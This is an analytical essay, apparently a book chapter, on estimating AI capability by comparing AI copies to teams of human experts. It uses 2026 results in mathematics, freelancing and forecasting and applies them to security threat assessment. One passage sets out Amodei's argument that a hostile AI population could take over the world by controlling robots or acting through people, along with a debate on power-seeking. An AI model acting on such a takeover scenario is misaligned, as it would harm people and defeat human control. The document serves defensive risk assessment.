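Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated videos and small games. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

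Opus 5.5, which chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 AI researchers, matched a freelancer on only about one project in five. The length of the projects doesn't explain this, since the median one took the freelancer about 11.5 hours, well within the time horizons that METR reports for software. But many of the projects require trained visual judgment or involve video and three-dimensional models, and no program can determine whether an animation looks amateurish.

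A score of 41.3% is somewhat closer to human level than it sounds. If two equally good freelancers did every project, evaluators would judge the second one's work at least as good as the first's about 50% of the time, or more if there were ties. Fable 5.2 might therefore be close to an ordinary freelancer on average. But an average is little help to a client who needs every part of a project to be right, and an ordinary freelancer is a much lower standard than the top experts on the imagined team.

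The score rose about 16-fold in 13 months, so a claim that AI fails at nearly all freelance work may be out of date.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Groups of AI copies need separate tests, because copies that match experts one at a time may still combine their work badly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

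Metaculus normally scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. If these points use that scale, a lead of 20 means assigning about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% where the other team said 50%. A lead of 0.26 means assigning about 0.3% more.

For questions that resolve within months, the tie is direct evidence that ten bots are worth about ten professionals. It doesn't show that ten thousand bots would match ten thousand professionals, because the bots' errors may overlap more than the professionals' do. Forecasts can also be combined by averaging, which takes almost no coordination, so the tie supports the premise about skill much more than the premise that copies work together as well as people do.

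### The 950 agents

A larger group of agents worked together on a search in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. If each agent worked at human speed throughout, together they put in

950 × 21 = 19,950 hours

or almost exactly ten expert-years. No agent had more than 21 hours to think, though, so the count is useful only because a search through databases is parallel work.

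People disagree about how much of the discovery belongs to the agents. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as saying it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on transcripts of users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

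Guidance could change the estimate a lot. Suppose a biologist's advice let the agents skip nine-tenths of the data. Without it, they would have needed ten times as many hours, or 100 expert-years instead of 10, so the biologist's afternoon of work would have saved 90 expert-years. The agents' instructions and working records would be the best evidence of how much guidance mattered.

If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, a human team had also managed the task. The case then fits the lower bound, because the copies did in a day something that experts can do, and it gives no reason to think the copies went beyond them. As of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does, and finding out takes laboratory work.

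### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In mathematics, AI systems have clearly done more than match individual experts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked what had happened to the top 100. In the previous six months, AIs or people with heavy AI assistance had resolved 32, which is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Ranking problems by mentions is imperfect, since a problem can be famous because it is easy to explain, but it avoids counting only the problems that AI happened to solve.

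An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, provides a rough check on the human rate. It collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time to resolve them fits a half-life of about 100 years, though this estimate has several likely biases. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 290 open conjectures every six months, or 0.35 of djbinder's 100, and would need about 56 years to resolve 32 of them.

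djbinder found no support for the idea that AI's success comes mainly from finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Counterexamples might seem to suit AI because a computer can try many candidates and a single exception is enough to refute a conjecture about all graphs or all whole numbers, while a proof has to cover every case.

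### VP ≠ VNP

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. It concerns two quantities that look almost identical. For a square grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In a larger n-by-n grid, both quantities combine products of n entries, with one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 30-by-30 grid has about 2.7 × 10³² such products.

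A computer can find the determinant without calculating every term in the sum. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the computer can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the entries on the diagonal. This takes roughly n³ steps, or 27,000 for a grid with 30 rows. The method doesn't work for the permanent, because adding a multiple of one row to another changes it. A standard method for the permanent takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which is 32 billion for 30 rows and roughly doubles with every row added.

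VP is roughly the class of formulas that need only a *polynomial* number of additions and multiplications, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among VNP's hardest members. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, or equivalently, that no method can calculate the permanent in polynomially many steps. The conjecture is an arithmetic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

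Proving it requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs written by AI, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Claude's paper is 70 pages long. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* that its Lean version is about 73,000 lines.

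Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Amnon Shashua as saying that a human mathematician would never have thought of the mathematical tools Claude chose. Shashua runs an AI company, and nobody can know that no human would ever have thought of them. But 47 years of work had not produced a proof by any method.

It would have been hard to estimate beforehand how long a team of 10,000 experts would need to solve this problem. Suppose that 100 specialists had each spent a tenth of their time on it since 1979, for a total of 470 expert-years. The team would do that much work in 17 days. By that count alone it should have finished within a month, but the problem's history gave hardly any reason to expect a proof within ten years. When a problem is unsolved because nobody has had the right idea, the expert-years already spent on it are a poor guide to how many more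 it needs.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The other result concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer requires n of them.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller matrices, so the saving repeats at every level. Each time the matrix's width n doubles, the number of steps increases 7-fold instead of 8-fold, which gives a total of about n^2.81.

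The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach for very large matrices. It can't be below 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1990 that it is below 2.3755. Over the next 34 years, other researchers lowered that bound by about 0.004.

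In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2.25, found by one of its models. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi, compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by 55 centimetres. In November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, this one that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method and that the exponent has a formal proof in Lean.

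Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 32 times n², ignoring constant factors.

This case would have misled an estimator in both directions. At the record's pace since 1990, it would have taken about a thousand years to fall to 2.25, so a forecast from past progress would have put the October result far out of the team's reach. But if the estimator had asked experts whether a huge team could eventually reach 2.1, they might well have said yes. Reaching 2.1 is impossible for any team or AI, so the premise that the team could do the task fails, but an impossible task looks just like a hard one until someone proves that it can't be done.

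Neither result makes computers faster in practice. thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a practical case where the new matrix multiplication method is faster, because it helps only with matrices far larger than anyone uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October, though he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians had absorbed the ideas.

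### The other 3,600 problems

Successes are easier to interpret when the number of attempts is public. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, after giving its unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try, mostly with a single prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%, and that Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers. Of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, the model thus made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%.

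That success rate would be low on an exam, but it is astonishing for open problems. It could also be higher, since the model used on average only about three hours' worth of ordinary computing per result. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, which equals 1 to 200 hours of expert work at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks. If the failed attempts used as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts took the equivalent of 2 to 400 expert-years. The team of ten thousand supplies 400 expert-years in about two weeks, and nobody would have predicted that it could solve 234 open problems in that time. On this kind of task, converting tokens into expert-years therefore greatly understates what the model can do.

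Part of the explanation may be how much one model knows. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model used it to solve two of the problems, which he thought "could not be farther apart". Few specialists in either area would have known the trick, and the model could try it wherever it might fit.

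The failures would be at least as informative, but OpenAI has not published them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, a reprint from The Economist, points out that outsiders can't tell which problems the model couldn't solve. If the failures were concentrated in certain areas, an estimator could set a low bound for those areas and a high one elsewhere. If they were scattered at random, the model might solve many of those problems with more attempts.

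A November 2026 Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems lists P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes a more modest advance on elliptic curves, a type of equation. The *rank* of such a curve measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November, searches with AI raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit.

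Whether a problem counts as solved also depends on what the estimator wanted. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had produced with Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the Lean code was 17 million lines long and passed several independent checks, while Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers took more than 250,000 pages. Others have since cut the code to as little as 76,000 lines. But the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof does nothing to answer the question "why?"

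Alpöge and Claude have done the task if it was only to find out whether the hypothesis is true. When they released the proof, they had not yet explained to other mathematicians why it is true, which a human team that took ten years might have done. The proof also involved an expert in the subject, so it is evidence about an expert working with an AI, not about copies of the AI working alone.

### Setting a separate bound for each kind of work

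On some problems, the AI systems of 2026 went beyond what all mathematicians had achieved in decades, but the best public system fell short of a single freelancer on more than half of a set of ordinary commissions. No single team is the right stand-in for such a system, so estimators have to set the bound separately for each task. An estimator who picks ten thousand experts because of the mathematics will badly overestimate the system's ability to make animated videos, and one who picks a mediocre freelancer because of the videos will badly underestimate its ability in mathematics.

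Success rates can also vary widely within one job. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. If a project consisted of equal amounts of these three kinds of work, and people had to redo every failed task from the beginning, they would still have to do about 54% of the work. Even with unlimited copies of the agents that finished instantly, the project would go less than twice as fast. Someone who looked only at the monitoring tasks would expect it to go almost five times as fast.

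Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems already provides some evidence suited to this approach. For each problem, mathematicians estimate how many people have seriously tried it, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guess how long the person best placed to solve it would need to have a 50% chance of success. When an AI solves one of these problems, an estimator can use these figures to judge roughly how much human effort the AI has matched on that problem, without imagining a team. The figures are guesses, but mathematicians who know the problem made them before the AI solved it. Similar ratings for problems in engineering or biology would be very useful.

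Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Physics still depends on experiments, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out. The results of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about tasks that rely less on pure deduction.

For the vaccine project, an estimator could go through the team's jobs one at a time. METR's results support a high bound for the programmers who write the trial's software. TasteVal gives some support for the people who choose the next experiment, though less than if the experiments ran on a computer. The Metaculus tie covers forecasts of where the virus will spread over the next few months. The Remote Labor Index suggests keeping human designers for the training videos that clinics will need. None of these results is evidence about growing the cells, so the estimator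 has no measured bound for that job.

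## How to use the comparison in a threat assessment

A threat assessment is an estimate of the harm someone could do and of what it would take to stop them. Security agencies regularly assess foreign armies and spy services, so they already have methods for judging large, skilled groups of people. Describing an AI as such a group lets them use those methods, though an estimate that is too low does more damage in a threat assessment than in a forecast about vaccines.

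### Fifty million geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, after fifty million people have appeared somewhere in the world. Each is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes.

The scenario uses the definition of "powerful AI" from his earlier essay on AI's benefits. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers used to train it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless it has to wait for the physical world or other software.

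Even if the copies work only human hours, on these figures they would do between 10 million expert-years of work per calendar year (a million copies at ten times human speed) and 5 billion (50 million copies at a hundred times human speed). The difference hardly matters for Amodei's purpose, because even the lower figure would double the world's research workforce of roughly ten million. He thinks a competent official would probably call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". But an official who wanted to know whether the country could do a particular thing by a certain date would need a much narrower range.

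Amodei lists five kinds of risk. The expert-team comparison helps with part of each.

| Risk | The adviser's worry | What the comparison can help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The country is hostile and could dominate the world | What it could do, but not what it wants |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists use some of its people to do far more harm | Whether copies could replace the specialists the terrorists lack |
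| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or company controls it and gains dominant power | How much more labour its owner has than rivals |
| Economic disruption | It trades peacefully but causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth | Which jobs copies could do, but not how governments would respond |
| Indirect effects | Its inventions change the world too quickly | How soon inventions might arrive, but not how people would react |

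On autonomy, Amodei argues that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He considers the AIs' lack of bodies the best counterargument, but answers that they could take control of existing robots and vehicles, design better ones, or act through people, many of whom already work for someone they have never met. This is reasonable over several years, but less so over a shorter period, because building robots takes time. A data centre also depends on outside electricity, which makes it more vulnerable than a real country. This vulnerability gives little protection if the danger comes from the owner, who has no reason to switch the data centre off.

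An assessor should estimate capability and intent separately, from different evidence, because counting copies doesn't show whether the AIs would choose to take over. Amodei rejects both the view that they never would and the view that they inevitably would. Some readers of his essay thought he dismissed the second view too easily. One argued that power helps with almost any goal, and that any sufficiently capable agent will discover this. Another replied that a programming agent might recognise that seizing power would help it finish a program, yet still just write the code, because its training had shaped it to do so.

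### Why the country is a useful size

Another reader found it suspicious that the threat should be exactly the size of a country. The reader argued that humanity might cope with 50 million geniuses, but that 50 trillion of them in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times faster than people, would make humanity irrelevant. The reader asked why anyone should prepare for a threat the size of a country when the danger might be far larger by the time it mattered.

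The best reply in the discussion was that a population of trillions of AI copies would probably have to grow out of a population of millions. The hardware that companies plan to build could run only millions, and if people lose control at that stage, plans for trillions in the asteroid belt are useless. An AI that improved itself quickly enough might skip the stage, but the reply is still a good reason to plan for the country of millions first.

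A country is also a convenient unit because it can do many things at once. The country Amodei describes could divide its people among software, cyber operations, research, diplomacy and personal relationships, and officials have experience of rivals that do all of these. The exact population is less important. The AI 2027 scenario reaches its crisis with about 400,000 AI copies working at 79 times human speed, which supply about 32 million expert-years per year. Amodei's 50 million, at ten times human speed, supply about sixteen times as much.

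Many threats require far fewer people than a country has, so an adviser who prepares only for 50 million geniuses may overlook what a thousand could do.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, is about preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, in consultation with experts, sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" (OC) categories. Each category covers operations up to roughly the size in the table, from one person to a team of a thousand.

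| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

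An OC4 operation uses 100 expert-years, and a three-year OC5 operation uses 3,000. RAND estimates that each leading state can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

The strongest attackers have more than labour and money. Their experts are years ahead of publicly known methods, and they can use legal cover, infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND warns against judging such a state by what an attack would cost from scratch, because the state has already paid for most of it. So an operator who gave a billion dollars to a thousand expert copies of an AI would match OC5's headcount and budget, but not necessarily its capability.

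The categories describe the size of an operation, which readers can mistake for the size of an organisation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the most sophisticated cyber-espionage organisations as having more than 1,000 personnel, but a state's whole workforce can be far larger. RAND cites an FBI director's testimony implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. On that figure, a thousand-person operation would occupy less than 1% of them.

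The figures for the strongest attackers are also the least certain. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the top two categories. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted had seen state attacks that never became public, so an estimate based only on known attacks will be too low.

RAND still uses these categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas, which can leak in a conversation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced states.

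### Teams and years in company policies

AI companies use similar comparisons to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, the company assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

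Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement. To double overall progress, research would then have to improve algorithms at three times the ordinary rate. With a returns exponent of 0.5 and no other limits, that would take nine times the research labour.

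The wording of such a threshold matters a lot. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar.

Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. METR had calculated from an unredacted company report that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The gap between 1.97 and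 the threshold of 2 is surely smaller than the error in the estimate. The forecasts behind the November decision are not public, so outsiders can't check them.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is based on one person's expertise. The company asks whether a model could fill the role of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, for a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates but no such specialist. The baseline is what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing the model to one specialist rather than a large team makes sense here, because a group that lacks only one rare skill gains more from a single specialist than from ten thousand other people.

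OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity does not mention a team. In September, the company decided that its Astra model had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI does use time: in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model could reach the Critical level by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

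iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 of Google's policy required the highest level of security for models that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI. A model could meet this standard if it could replace each team separately, even if Google could not afford to replace them all at once. Anthropic's condition, by contrast, is about replacing its whole research staff and takes the cost into account.

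Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, notes that Google merged the risks of automated AI research with those of misaligned AI. Google also added a security level that builds on RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The commentary criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement.

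A company can sometimes compare its own work with that of a real group. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a goal of making its internal testing of some safeguards at least as good as the combined work of hundreds of outside testers.

### A worked example: a year of work in a month

Suppose a company has designed its security to withstand a state team of 1,000 people working for a year. It wants to know whether a state with a certain AI system could achieve as much as that team against the same defences in 30 days.

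The team supplies 1,000 expert-years. The table gives a low and a high case for the AI. All the inputs are illustrative, and both cases assume that copies of the AI match the team's experts at any work that doesn't require a human.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Speed multiple, for finished work | 1 | 10 |
| Relative hours | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the copies' work that is not wasted | 10% | 50% |
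| Share of the team's work that only people can do | 10% | 1% |
| Days in the year when the team can only wait | 61 | 14 |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives the useful labour the copies supply per calendar year, which is 10,000 expert-years in the low case and 10 million in the high case. The copies have to do 900 expert-years of the team's work in the low case and 990 in the high case. By this count, the work takes 33 days in the low case and under an hour in the high case.

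But much of the work may be serial. If every working day of the team's year depends on the one before, the copies' speed and hours shorten only the working days. The operation then takes 61 + 304 ÷ 2 = 213 days (seven months) in the low case, which misses the deadline, and 14 + 351 ÷ 40 ≈ 23 days in the high case, which meets it.

People still have to do part of the work, which in the low case is 100 expert-years. Finishing that within a month would take 1,200 people, more than the whole original team. In the high case it would take 120 people. A state with tens of thousands of hackers could probably find enough people in either case, but a criminal group with the same AI could not. The assessor therefore has to specify who is using the AI as well as which system it is.

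The assessor should next find out which inputs change the answer. The low case would still take seven months with ten times as many copies, but 76 days with ten times the speed, 61 of them spent waiting. If those 61 days are unavoidable, no number of copies and no speed can meet a 30-day deadline. If the wait is only 14 days, the copies have to finish work at about 5.5 times human speed to meet it, given the high case's hours. The assessor should therefore spend little time counting chips and much more measuring speed and finding out which delays in past operations the teams could have avoided.

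The assumption about skill needs its own evidence. OpenAI's finding about Astra supports it for some technical work. However, RAND's strongest teams also include people who carry out physical operations and gather intelligence from human sources. Experts at the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human-source intelligence the most important threat to research secrets. OpenAI's finding is not evidence that copies can do either kind of work, or that they know the unpublished methods of a state's best experts.

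A faster operation also leaves time for more attempts. RAND's scores are estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the overall chance is higher with many attempts. If each operation takes 23 days, the same copies can make almost 16 attempts in a year. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be about 81%, compared with 10% for the team's single attempt. The 81% figure is too high because the attempts would not be fully independent: defenders learn from failures and can use AI themselves. Still, a company that asked only whether one operation could finish in a month would miss the added risk from repeated attempts.

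The assessor could then report that, if the copies match experts at desk work, the operation would take between three weeks and seven months, depending mainly on speed and waiting time. The reader also needs a separate estimate of the chance that the copies do match experts.

### What state weapons programmes achieved

The example assumed that the thousand people would succeed, but past biological weapons programmes show that a large team may not. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examined archives for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that these programmes rarely achieved what their planners expected, however much money they received.

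The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest, and it lasted for decades. By some estimates it employed as many as 60,000 people at its peak, enough to supply 100,000 person-years in 20 months. It produced weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it achieved much less than its size would suggest, largely because of how the state organised it. Secrecy kept people at different sites from sharing what they had learned, and much of their knowledge was tacit. In smaller covert programmes, such as Iraq's, the measures that hid the work also made it harder for staff to learn from one another.

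The headcount makes the Soviet failure look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the 60,000 people were not scientists. The historical record is also incomplete and would omit any programme that succeeded and stayed secret. Still, an assessor would have expected far too much if they had multiplied 60,000 people by 20 years and looked up what a civilian project of that size had achieved.

The record of these programmes is good evidence of what human teams achieve in secret, but much weaker evidence of what copies of an AI would achieve. An assessor should therefore ask what caused the failures before applying the same discount to an AI. Copies can share notes and do not resign, so they might avoid some of the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. They would still lack hands-on skill, and an operator who wanted secrecy might separate them as Soviet managers separated their staff.

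Both she and Anthropic treat scarce expertise as the main barrier. But if the important knowledge belongs to groups that have worked together for years, replacing a single specialist may help a new team less than Anthropic fears. Anthropic may still be right to set its threshold there, because setting it too low would do less harm than setting it too high.

### When a low estimate is the dangerous one

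A lower bound on an AI's capability is cautious when it supports a promise of benefits, but not when it sets the strength of a defence. If a health ministry is told that an AI could do at least as much as ten thousand vaccine researchers, and the AI does more, the benefits are larger than promised. But if a company builds its defences to stop a thousand attackers because an AI could do at least as much as they could, a more capable AI could break in. An assessor planning a defence therefore needs to estimate the most the AI could plausibly do.

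How unlikely a case can be and still deserve preparation depends on the costs. If protection costs C, prevents a loss of L, and has no other effects, it is worth buying when

probability of the threat > C ÷ L

Suppose preparing for the 23-day operation costs $50 million and a successful theft would cost $2 billion. The company should prepare if it gives the high case more than a 2.5% chance, even if it thinks the low case is much more likely.

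Companies have begun to act before they are sure of a model's capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and had paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. About three weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for proof would have meant weaker protection during those weeks.

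Excessive caution has drawbacks too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protections for research ideas to change how an organisation works, for instance by restricting researchers' travel and communication. Amodei warns that badly designed rules can destroy economic value and backfire. Anyone can also justify unlimited spending by inventing a bad enough case. An assessor can guard against this by building the high case from measurable inputs, such as the speed multiple of 10, and lowering it when the measured values are lower than assumed.

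The comparison can also help assessors judge whether a safeguard is large enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A copy of the model that works around the clock at ten times human speed does about 1.7 expert-years of work in 14 days. The delay therefore postpones a lot of work but gives human reviewers only two weeks to examine the model.

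The comparison sets no upper limit on an AI, so the most dangerous mistake is to call a defence safe because no human team could defeat it. RAND's highest security level protects against operations by about a thousand people over several years (OC5). AI Frontiers quotes Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, as saying that a Manhattan Project for AI would need only this level to protect it from an adversary like China. That may be true of China's human operatives, but if China also had the high-case AI, it would gain 10 million useful expert-years of labour each year. That is over 3,000 times the total labour of a three-year OC5 operation, and nobody has tested the security level against that much.

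### A checklist for someone else's assessment

1. Look for the number of people, the time they have and the task. "A country of geniuses" is too vague to test until the author adds a population, a speed and something specific for the country to do.
2. Find out who operates the AI. A state may already have the staff, legal cover and equipment that the copies lack.
3. Check that the evidence of skill comes from the same kind of work. A high score at finding software flaws is weak evidence about recruiting informants.
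4. See whether the speed refers to finished work or only to how fast the model produces text.
5. Ask which steps have to wait, and how many people would be needed to do the remaining human work by the deadline.
6. Look up what real teams of that size achieved, including the disappointing ones, and ask whether the causes of failure would also affect copies.
7. Separate what the AI could do from what it or its owner would want to do.
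8. Change one input at a time. If a modest change reverses the conclusion, the author should have evidence for that input.
9. Check the dates. The defences, the AI model and the human baseline may come from different years.
10. If the author offers a minimum, ask whether the reader will use it to promise a benefit or to build a defence. A defender also needs a high case.
11. Reject any reassurance that rests only on what people can't do.
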